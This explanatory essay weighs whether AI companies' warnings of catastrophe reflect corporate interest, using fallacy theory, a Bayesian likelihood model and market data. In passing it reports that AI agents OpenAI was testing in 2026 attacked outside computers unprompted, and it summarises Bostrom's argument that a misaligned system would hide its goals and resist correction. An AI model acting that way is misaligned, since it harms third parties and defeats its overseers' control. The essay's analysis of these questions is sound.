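# Is the catastrophic risk from AI a product of corporate and policy interests? How to weigh warnings that benefit those who give them

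## What do critics claim about warnings of AI catastrophe?

Frontier companies are the firms that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 the heads of all three have warned in public that AI could cause human extinction. Critics on the left and the right reply that the warnings serve the companies. Some say talk of doom advertises the product or draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Others say it brings in rules that only the richest firms can afford to follow. Lawmakers considering limits on AI hear much of the case for danger from people who profit from the technology, and have to decide how much of it to discount.

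A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society's basic functions. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that researchers who study present harms, such as biased decision software, also use "existential" for threats to a particular person or community, so two people who agree that AI poses an existential risk can mean different things.

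The companies warn of misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and of loss of control, in which the system itself acts against its makers' wishes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names both in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), along with serious economic disruption. The best-known argument about loss of control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). Training may leave a system with a goal that its designers did not intend. Whatever the goal, a capable system will achieve more of it if nobody switches the system off or edits the goal, and if it has more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to hide the goal, resist correction and gather resources. Amodei's own worry is more immediate and falls well short of extinction. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing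 attacked outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### From the open letters of 2023 to the resignations of 2026

Two open letters shaped the current public dispute. The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. A few DeepMind researchers signed. Executives of the major AI companies did not, as the Los Angeles Times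 reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and the first work in its footnotes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Even so, Bristow and colleagues report, researchers who work on present harms objected that the letter gave too much room to speculation and too little to the damage the industry was already doing.

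The other letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This time the heads of the leading companies did sign, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, along with Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement required nothing of them, whereas the pause in the letter they hadn't signed would have halted their next training run. A critic will see that choice as marketing. Amodei has since given a different reason for seeing no use in a pause in 2023. He said the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, so the extra months would have helped little.

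The statement drew suspicion the day it came out, when the Los Angeles Times published a technology writer's guess that the campaign was linked in some way to executives' calls for regulation. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had tried to head off one complaint by saying in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should address the risk of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and other immediate problems.

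On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators so that they serve an industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted to being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). A week later, Dario Amodei published a conciliatory reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which stressed speaking honestly about both risks and benefits. In August 2026, Amodei again defended the way Anthropic talks about risk, after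 an investor's remarks on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Fortune, 2026).

The largest wave of warnings came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people who make AI "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reports that other employees of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in public and two more people quit. On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk responded warmly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories.

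Rebuttals followed within days. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, said on 14 September that Amodei must be the most annoying chief executive in the country. The same day, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Two days later, Jacobin published *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in which the British socialist writer Richard Seymour called the warnings a sales pitch. The next day it published a reply by Leigh Phillips, another writer on the left. Ball wrote about the subject again in October.

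### Four claims inside one charge

"AI doom is corporate hype" combines at least four claims. The sincerity claim is that the speakers do not believe their warnings. The effect claim is that the warnings benefit the speakers. The cause claim is that the warnings are prominent because of this benefit. The truth claim is that the risk is therefore small.

The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe benefit corporate and policy interests is easy to confuse with the claim that the benefit causes the warnings. Umbrella shops gain from forecasts of rain, but forecasters don't predict rain to help the shops. The second claim implies that people would hear much less about extinction without the benefit. It doesn't require anyone to lie, since a company could hire, promote and quote people who sincerely fear AI, and do so because their fear is good for business.

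A critic can accept any of the first three claims without accepting the fourth. On sincerity, for example, the columnist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei means what he writes and that Altman and Musk do not. Yet Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely.

In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Phillips grants that technology firms profit from exaggeration and that earlier scares came to nothing. But Phillips points out that the wolves in the fable of the boy who cried wolf are real, and that the false alarms are dangerous because they leave the villagers unready. Bristow and colleagues list several ways that talk of existential risk helps companies, including with recruitment and investment. Some of the researchers they describe want colleagues to admit that such talk helps companies "regardless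 of the validity of that concern".

The best test case for the cause claim is Kayser-Bril (2026), *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that executives found in 2023 that talk of future extinction drew politicians away from discrimination and deepfakes, and pushed it for that reason. The evidence is mostly timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, while in September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the wording of the extinction statement. One weakness is that the account treats the March letter as an early move in the strategy, although the executives of the leading companies had not signed it. Even if the whole account is correct, it would explain why a European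 politician spoke of extinction in 2023 but would not affect the strength of Bostrom's argument, which was in print a year before OpenAI existed.

The word "therefore" in the truth claim matters because people also have reasons for thinking the risk small that don't depend on anyone's motives. Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation the day after the extinction statement, made the two kinds of argument separately. Bennett first argued on technical grounds that the models behind ChatGPT learned slowly from immense amounts of data, and that intelligence does not give limitless power in the physical world. Bennett then turned to commercial motives and the suggestion that licences for AI developers would shield established firms from competitors. A reader can judge the technical arguments without relying on the commercial ones. The point about slow learning concerned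 the models of 2023, when, as Amodei observes, models could not yet act coherently as agents in the world. The point about physical limits is as open to argument now as it was then.

The claim that "the risk is small" must also specify which risk. Several critics dismiss the risk of extinction but take lesser disasters seriously. Evidence that AI could cripple a country's hospitals or banks would reinforce their concern about lesser disasters without changing their view of extinction.

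### Who makes which version of the charge

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender come close to asserting all four. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they call extinction scenarios imaginary and say that corporate laboratories use them to misdirect regulators. Their words "posturing" and "maneuver" suggest bad faith, though they offer no evidence about what any executive privately believes. They argue for the truth claim separately, on the technical grounds that a language model produces fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna directs research, has attacked the ideas behind the warnings more than the sales motive. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of futurist ideologies that they see at work in the pursuit of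 human-level AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, criticizes hype in general. When Politico asked Whittaker in 2023 to name the most overhyped trend in technology, Whittaker declined to single one out. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) opens with that exchange and describes hype as a structural part of an economy dominated by venture capital.

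Seymour shows how a critic can move from one version of the claim to another. On X, Seymour had dismissed AI risk as "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game that the industry had played for more than a decade. In Jacobin, days later, Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and explained that sincere people could keep building something so dangerous because they believe unscrupulous people will build it if they don't. Seymour argued instead that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. In Seymour's view, researchers describe a regularity in the model's output as a "goal" and then reason as if that description were an inner cause that could produce further goals, such as survival. This argument does not answer the warnings if AI can be dangerous without inner goals. OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers, though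 no one had first established whether they wanted to.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, accuses the industry of "doom marketing" and denies that AI will exterminate anyone. But he also thinks that fear of extinction may now feed the popular movement against the companies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. Both points complicate the simple claim that warnings benefit the companies, because a warning that makes a product look impressive can also lead to a law against it.

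The free-market critics agree with the left that the warnings benefit AI companies, but disagree about how. Kayser-Bril and Hanna and Bender say that talk of extinction keeps regulation away from what the companies do today. Sacks says that it brings on regulation that hurts start-ups. Both could be partly right if the companies welcomed rules about remote dangers and fought rules about present ones, but the two accounts imply different lobbying. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided the people who call for rules into true believers and opportunists who expect to profit. He accepts that the believers are sincere but thinks they are wrong.

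Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta in 2023, is one of these critics mainly because he doubted that the warnings were true. The Conversation reported that he was unconvinced by the story of doom and wanted AI models to be open to all because they would become public infrastructure.

Other critics accept that the speakers mean what they say but object on other grounds. Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes the cause claim without the sincerity claim, arguing that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves the question of extinction open, treats other catastrophic harms as a clear danger, and asks why private companies should hold such power. Jacobin's *Is There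 a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) takes a similar line, and both articles treat the warnings, if true, as a reason to take power away from the companies.

### What would test each claim

The best test of the sincerity claim is conduct, especially how AI companies acted when legislators proposed rules that would bind them. The effect claim depends on whether warnings of catastrophe help sell AI or hide its present harms, and whether safety rules would protect the leading companies from rivals. If the cause claim is right, warnings should be less common among people with no commercial stake. The effect and cause claims also apply to advocates, governments and sceptics, who have their own gains and losses at stake.

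The truth claim depends on whether a speaker's motive logically counts against what they say at all. It also depends on when the words or actions of an interested party, meaning anyone who gains from being believed, carry information, and on how well earlier warnings from such people held up once someone could check them. Fully weighing a single warning, or judging the charge as a whole, requires considering all four claims together.

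## Does a speaker's motive count against what is said?

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to distrust a speaker's word, but it does not weaken an argument that the listener can check. Judging a claim true or false only by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) illustrates the fallacy with a theory that Karl Marx had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease explains why Marx wrote about alienation, a critic still has to find a flaw in the reasons he gave.

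Textbooks call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of the speaker's own interest a circumstantial ad hominem, from the Latin for "against the person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the measurements could still be sound.

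The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), used the term differently, for a charge of inconsistency, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." Krabbe and Walton, in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), call an attack on someone's interests a "bias" attack. They note that it is almost the opposite of a charge of inconsistency, because the complaint is that the speaker's opinion fits their interests too well.

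Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing based on fear. Krabbe and Walton illustrate the same problem with an imaginary coal company director, Wilma, who joins a discussion of acid rain. If Wilma says the problem is exaggerated, her opponents point to the coal company. If she says it is serious, they ask why she works there. Krabbe and Walton think it is fair to bring up the coal company and that doing so puts a burden on Wilma. But she must have some way to meet it, such as citing an investigation by an independent agency. If her opponents would dismiss anything she said, they have ended the discussion without learning anything about acid rain.

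### Arguments and testimony

The independent investigation helps Wilma because her opponents no longer have to trust her. Listeners can check an argument's premises and reasoning for themselves, but they have to take testimony on the speaker's word. Bostrom's argument that a capable system would have a reason to resist being switched off is equally good or bad whether it is repeated by an AI executive or by someone with no stake in AI. Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10 percent is closer to testimony. Listeners who cannot reconstruct the estimate have to judge how honest Hubinger is and how much he is in a position to know.

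Walton suggests questions to ask anyone who attacks a speaker in this way. One is whether the speaker's argument depends on their credibility. Another is whether the attacker concludes that the speaker's claim is false or only that their credibility is in doubt. The child in the smoking example may reasonably wonder whether the parent is sincere. But if the parent produces evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, the parent's own habit doesn't weaken that evidence.

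Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to build superhuman AI, take a harder line. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that people can learn a little from executives' motives about how far to trust the executives, but not much about the danger. This is right about the arguments in their book but too strong as a general rule, because much of what outsiders know about the newest systems comes from the companies. Axios points out that the laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them. If an executive says that an unreleased model behaved dangerously in a test, outsiders' estimate of the danger should depend partly on how honest they think the executive is. But the owners of the computers that OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026 did not need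 to rely on OpenAI to know that the agents had behaved dangerously.

Refusing to rely on any testimony would be a mistake. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, note that a good argument sometimes rests mainly on who holds a view. For example, people accept that humans are warming the climate because climate scientists believe it, and few people could check the physics themselves.

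Motive can also affect which arguments people hear. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) describes a juror who knows that an attorney will look for experts who support her side. The juror may discount the experts' testimony without suspecting any of them of bias. A company could likewise publish only sound arguments for the danger of AI and still mislead people by leaving out the sound arguments against it. Readers can correct for this by looking for the missing arguments, such as Bennett's technical reasons for doubt, and checking those too.

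### What a debunking argument would have to show

The origin of a belief does sometimes count against it. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, Kahane points out, the belief is unjustified even if it happens to be true, because the coin has no connection with the truth. A debunking argument makes the same complaint about some other cause, such as vanity or self-interest. Kahane sets it out as two premises and a conclusion. Applied to an executive who warns about AI, it would run as follows:

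- **Causal premise:** The executive believes that AI could cause a catastrophe because the belief is profitable.
- **Epistemic premise:** Profit leads people to this belief whether or not it is true.
- **Conclusion:** The executive's belief is unjustified.

This argument assumes that the executive is sincere. A critic who thinks executives do not believe their own warnings cannot use it, since there is no belief to debunk.

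The causal premise holds only if self-interest explains the belief so fully that evidence played no part, so naming a cause is not enough to establish it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) describes believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both helps to cause the belief and is a good reason for it. Most beliefs also have irrelevant causes somewhere in their history. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more talented musician, but that is no objection to relativity.

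This is hard to show even of people on an AI company's payroll. If a company hires researchers because they already fear AI, its money does not explain their fear. Another researcher might join for the salary, pick up the fear from colleagues, and later find good evidence for it in the company's tests. By Kahane's standard, the origin of that belief does not undermine it, because the researcher now holds it for good reasons, unless self-interest has also distorted how the researcher reads the evidence.

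To debunk belief in AI risk in general, a critic would also have to explain why some people held it before there was any product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting the company would probably increase the danger. Advocates have their own interests, including donations and status, so a critic could try to debunk their beliefs too, but that separate argument would need its own evidence that these interests caused the beliefs.

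The cause claim, that warnings are prominent because they benefit the companies, undermines the audience's beliefs more. A senator's only reason for thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe might be that so many experts in the news say so. If the companies' money determines which experts appear in the news, the senator is in the same position as Ballantyne's juror. The number of alarmed experts in the news is then weak evidence of what experts in general think, so the senator's belief loses its support, even though every one of those experts may be sincere and well informed.

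Even a successful debunking argument would not show that the risk is small. Kahane stresses that an unjustified belief may still be true, and that people on both sides of a dispute may hold their beliefs for bad reasons. An investor, for example, may think AI is safe because their investment depends on it. A listener who discounts both the investor and the executive has to rely on other evidence.

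### How much a warning weighs

A motive rarely destroys all of a speaker's credibility, so a listener needs some way to judge how much is left. Traditional methods of evaluating arguments don't provide one, as Hahn, Harris and Corner observe in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, but probability theory can help. A listener's prior is the probability they give to a claim before considering new evidence. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of that evidence, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 does neither.

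Suppose there is a probability *s* that a speaker will warn whatever the facts. Otherwise the speaker is honest, warning if a certain piece of evidence appears and staying silent if it does not. The evidence appears with probability *a* if the risk is real and *b* if it is not.

If the risk is real, a warning can come about in two ways. Either the speaker was going to warn anyway, which has probability *s*, or the speaker was honest and the evidence appeared, which has probability (1 − *s*)*a*. If the risk is not real, the same reasoning applies with *b* in place of *a*. Dividing one total by the other gives:

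likelihood ratio = [*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

Let *a* be 0.8 and *b* be 0.2, so that the evidence is four times as likely to appear if the risk is real. The table shows how a warning should change the belief of a listener whose prior is 10 percent.

| Chance that the speaker warns whatever the facts (*s*) | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
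|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | about 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | about 1.07 | about 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The last column comes from converting the prior to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, which is about 31 percent.

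As *s* rises, the ratio falls towards 1 but never below it. The top of the fraction exceeds the bottom by (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*), which cannot be negative as long as the evidence is at least as likely when the risk is real as when it is not. At worst, a motive of this kind makes the warning uninformative, because the speaker would have given it in any case. A warning from a company with shares to sell should therefore not lower a listener's estimate from 10 percent to 5 percent.

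Learning about a motive late can rightly lower a belief. Suppose a listener thought the speaker was a disinterested scientist and went from 10 to 31 percent. The listener then finds out that the speaker owns a large stake in an AI company, and raises *s* from 0 to 0.9. The listener should now go back down to 11 percent. This fall of 20 points only withdraws trust that the speaker had not earned. It is not evidence that AI is safe, though it may feel like it. Someone who reached 31 percent by working through Bostrom's argument has no reason to change their estimate.

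The weight of a warning depends on the speaker's evidence as well as their honesty. If the evidence does not distinguish well between a real risk and a false alarm, so that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, a perfectly honest speaker's warning has a ratio of 1.5. That is no better than the ratio for a speaker who has good evidence but a 50% chance of warning whatever it shows. The people who resigned from AI companies in 2026 may have been entirely sincere, but sincerity alone does not show that they could foresee an extinction years away.

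A speaker's eagerness to warn does not weaken the evidence their silence provides. The speaker stays silent only when honest and without evidence, so the ratio for silence is (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) divided by (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*). The (1 − *s*) cancels, which leaves 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, unless the speaker is certain to warn. If an advocacy group that condemns nearly every new AI model raises no objection to one, its silence should reduce a 10 percent probability that the model is dangerous to about 3 percent. Such silences are rare, however, and they are weaker evidence if the speaker also has a reason to keep quiet, as a company does when it wants to sell the model.

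Additional warnings add little evidence when the speakers have the same interest. Suppose that five people all warn, and that *s* is 0.5 for each of them. If their motives and their evidence are independent, their ratios multiply to about 7.6, which raises a prior of 10 percent to 46 percent. Now suppose that they all work for one company, whose interests either make all of them warn whatever the facts or influence none of them. Their combined ratio is then about 1.3, slightly less than the ratio for one of them alone. Five honest people looking at separate evidence would often disagree even if the risk were real, so complete agreement makes the shared motive a more likely explanation. If they share both the motive and the evidence, their five warnings count exactly as much as one. When employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed with Coxon in September 2026, their number mattered less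 than whether they had seen different evidence and had different things to gain.

The formula does not give the size of *s* for a particular speaker. Ballantyne warns against reasoning that one's own view is correct, that a well-informed opponent must therefore be mistaken, and that bias must explain the mistake. Anyone who reasons this way will never learn from an opponent. A better method is to identify something that tends to bias such judgments, confirm that it applies to the speaker, and look for anything that might counteract it. In Ballantyne's example, a father says that his son played best in a school music contest. Other listeners can discount the father's opinion, unless he is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism.

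AI executives' financial interests could bias them either toward or against giving warnings, because a warning that impresses investors can also lead to a ban. A large financial interest therefore does not by itself imply a large *s*. A warning would be a reason to lower *s* if it cost the speaker money, but not if it cost nothing and nobody could check it.

A message can itself make listeners doubt the speaker. Collins and colleagues ran experiments in which people judged expected and unexpected claims, such as a nurse's assertion that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants trusted a source less after an unexpected claim. The formula gives the same result. With *s* at 0.5, a listener who thinks the risk is only 10 percent likely to be real should respond to a warning by raising the probability that the speaker would have warned anyway from 50 to 79 percent. A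 listener who thinks the risk is 90 percent likely to be real should raise it only to 57 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same warning and form different opinions of the person who gave it. The sceptic should still raise the probability that the risk is real from 10 to 14 percent, a figure that already accounts for the loss of trust. Lowering it again because the speaker now seems dishonest would count the same doubt twice.

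### Do companies with dangerous products hide the danger?

Collins and colleagues compare two mathematical models of an unreliable source. In the model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, the word of an unreliable source has no connection with the truth, so listeners should ignore it. In the model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, it can also be evidence against what the source says. If a used-car dealer says that one car is better than another, a customer may conclude the opposite, which makes sense if the dealer knows which car is worse and wants to get rid of it. In the same way, a warning about AI would be evidence against the risk if companies were more likely to give one when there was no danger than when there was.

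One argument implies that it does. According to this argument, companies with dangerous products hide the danger, so a company that advertises the danger must not have a dangerous product. Kayser-Bril draws the contrast on which the argument relies, but not its conclusion. Cigarette companies cast doubt on the evidence against smoking and the nuclear industry played down the risk of accidents, whereas AI executives announce that their products could wipe out civilization.

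A company's warning can be evidence against the danger if the company is more likely to give it when the danger is not real. Suppose that a company would warn with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, so a warning changes odds of 1 to 9 into 0.4 to 9. Anyone who accepts those two probabilities and starts with a prior of 10 percent must then lower it to about 4 percent.

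But the tobacco and nuclear power industries both had dangerous products, so their history may justify only the 0.2. It isn't evidence of how often companies with harmless products claim that those products could kill everyone, and it is hard to think of any outside AI that do. If that second probability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ratio would be 2, and the same warning would raise a prior of 10 percent to 18 percent.

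AI may be a special case, as a critic can reply, because danger makes the product look powerful. But a company whose AI really was dangerous would have the same reason to advertise the danger. Suppose that without this sales motive a company would warn with probability 0.2 if its product were dangerous and 0.05 if it were harmless. Suppose also that the sales motive gives any company a 40 percent chance of warning, whether or not its product is dangerous. The probabilities of a warning then rise to 0.52 and 0.43, a ratio of about 1.2, so the warning is again weak evidence that the danger is real.

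To rescue the argument, the critic would have to show that a company with a dangerous product has a reason to keep quiet that a company with a safe one lacks, and that this reason outweighs the appeal of looking powerful. Fear of a ban isn't such a reason, because lawmakers who believe a false alarm may ban a safe product too. Fear of lawsuits is more promising, because a company with a safe product can't be sued over a disaster that never happens.

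Yet fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to warn. In 2014, large tobacco companies stepped up the warnings on their own e-cigarettes. A packet from Altria, the maker of Marlboro, described nicotine as addictive and very toxic. According to *Big tobacco is ramming home message about the dangers of e-cigarettes* (Iyengar, 2014), industry experts and critics thought the companies wanted legal protection or a better image. Robert Jackler, a Stanford professor who studies e-cigarette advertising, suspected "a cynical business strategy". He may well have been right about the motive, but nicotine is still addictive. One case cannot show how often companies behave like this, but it does show that a company can have selfish reasons to warn of a real danger.

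A company can also hide a danger only if other people do not already know about it. Bostrom had published the case for an AI catastrophe before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so neither company could have kept the idea secret by saying nothing. The premise is more plausible for things only the companies can see, such as the behaviour of an unreleased model. A company that found something alarming just before a launch would have a strong reason not to mention it.

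AI executives also do not advertise the danger to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He signed the statement on extinction that same year. If companies hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones, we would have to count his silence before Congress as evidence for the danger and his signature as evidence against it.

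## Do warnings of catastrophe sell AI or hide its present harms?

Warnings of catastrophe could help an AI company in two ways, either of which could happen without the other. First, investors, customers and job applicants may reason that a machine able to end civilization must be very powerful, and that such power is worth paying for. Second, politicians and journalists who are busy with a future disaster may have less time for the biased software, lost jobs, copyright disputes and pollution that AI causes now. The charge that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from present harms is called the distraction argument.

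### How danger could advertise a product

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. He assumed that the software can read emotions, which is what its vendors want people to believe. Merkley had nothing to sell, so criti-hype can help a company even when it comes from an opponent. Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all* applied the idea to stories of AI that fires nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips.

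Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings of September 2026 help sell AI, "intentional or not". Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat to the species. Serazio writes that an AI that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails", but accepts that the risks may also be real.

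Investors may matter more here than customers, because the companies need outside money to build data centres. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) says that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress potential investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of a machine that could match people at every intellectual task hold investors' interest for longer than ordinary hype does, because they are set so far in the future that nobody can check them. If that machine might also destroy humanity, a venture capitalist who backs a company promising to build it safely can regard an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. Belsunces Gonçalves bases this theory on what industry leaders have said and written, and does not test it on investors.

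*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) connects the sales mechanism to the sociology of moral panics. In Stanley Cohen's classic account, the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the group they hold responsible, experts propose remedies, and harsh measures outlast the scare. The people who stir up such a panic usually want to suppress what they condemn. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic is unusual because its main promoters are executives, chief scientists and investors at the leading laboratories, and its target is an imaginary, hyper-capable version of their own software. Protesters then make things worse by attacking "AI", a word that covers many unrelated technologies, as one menacing thing.

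Much of this argument depends on the word "panic". Luccioni and LaCroix use it to mean outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so calling the fear of AI a panic assumes that the danger is small and can't be evidence that it is. They could still be right about who profits, but they don't measure whether anyone invested or bought more after hearing a warning.

### What investors, customers and voters have done

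Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the pause letter of March 2023, and Seymour observes in Jacobin that talk of extinction "hasn’t hurt business". But ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the letter, and its huge popularity could have caused both the investment and the alarm.

An event study could help to separate the two. It compares how shares moved just after a piece of news with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes an event study of AI, but its events are releases of new models by companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The shares most exposed to AI did especially well around those dates. Investors evidently reward signs that AI is powerful, but a company can provide those signs by releasing a good model, without warning of catastrophe.

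Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 by type of harm, then tested whether shares that moved with each type of news earned higher returns. Only the category labelled "misinformation" had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with that news returned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that rose least, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But the peaks in that category came mostly from news about AI laws and government policy. The method produced no usable measure for news about the safety and failures of AI systems, the category closest to loss of control.

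The nearest thing to a natural experiment came on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.48 percent and its technology sector fell 1.67 percent. The chipmaker Nvidia lost more than 3 percent, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, says the stocks split because investors had begun to distinguish companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. In Japan, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent, according to *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

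That Monday's share prices are a poor test of whether danger sells AI, though one might have expected these shares to rise if it did. Amodei had proposed building more slowly, which would hurt a chipmaker whether or not the danger impressed investors. Coxon and Hubinger had warned of extinction the week before. Oil prices, bond yields and the prospect of higher interest rates were also weighing on the market that day. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public, so no share price could show how the warnings affected the companies whose leaders and staff gave them.

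AI companies' advertising is a clue to what they think attracts customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials suggest using AI to organize a book club or help with a eulogy. A company that believed danger attracted customers would presumably hint at it in its advertising. Danger could still attract investors, who are buying a share of future profits and may not care about these everyday uses.

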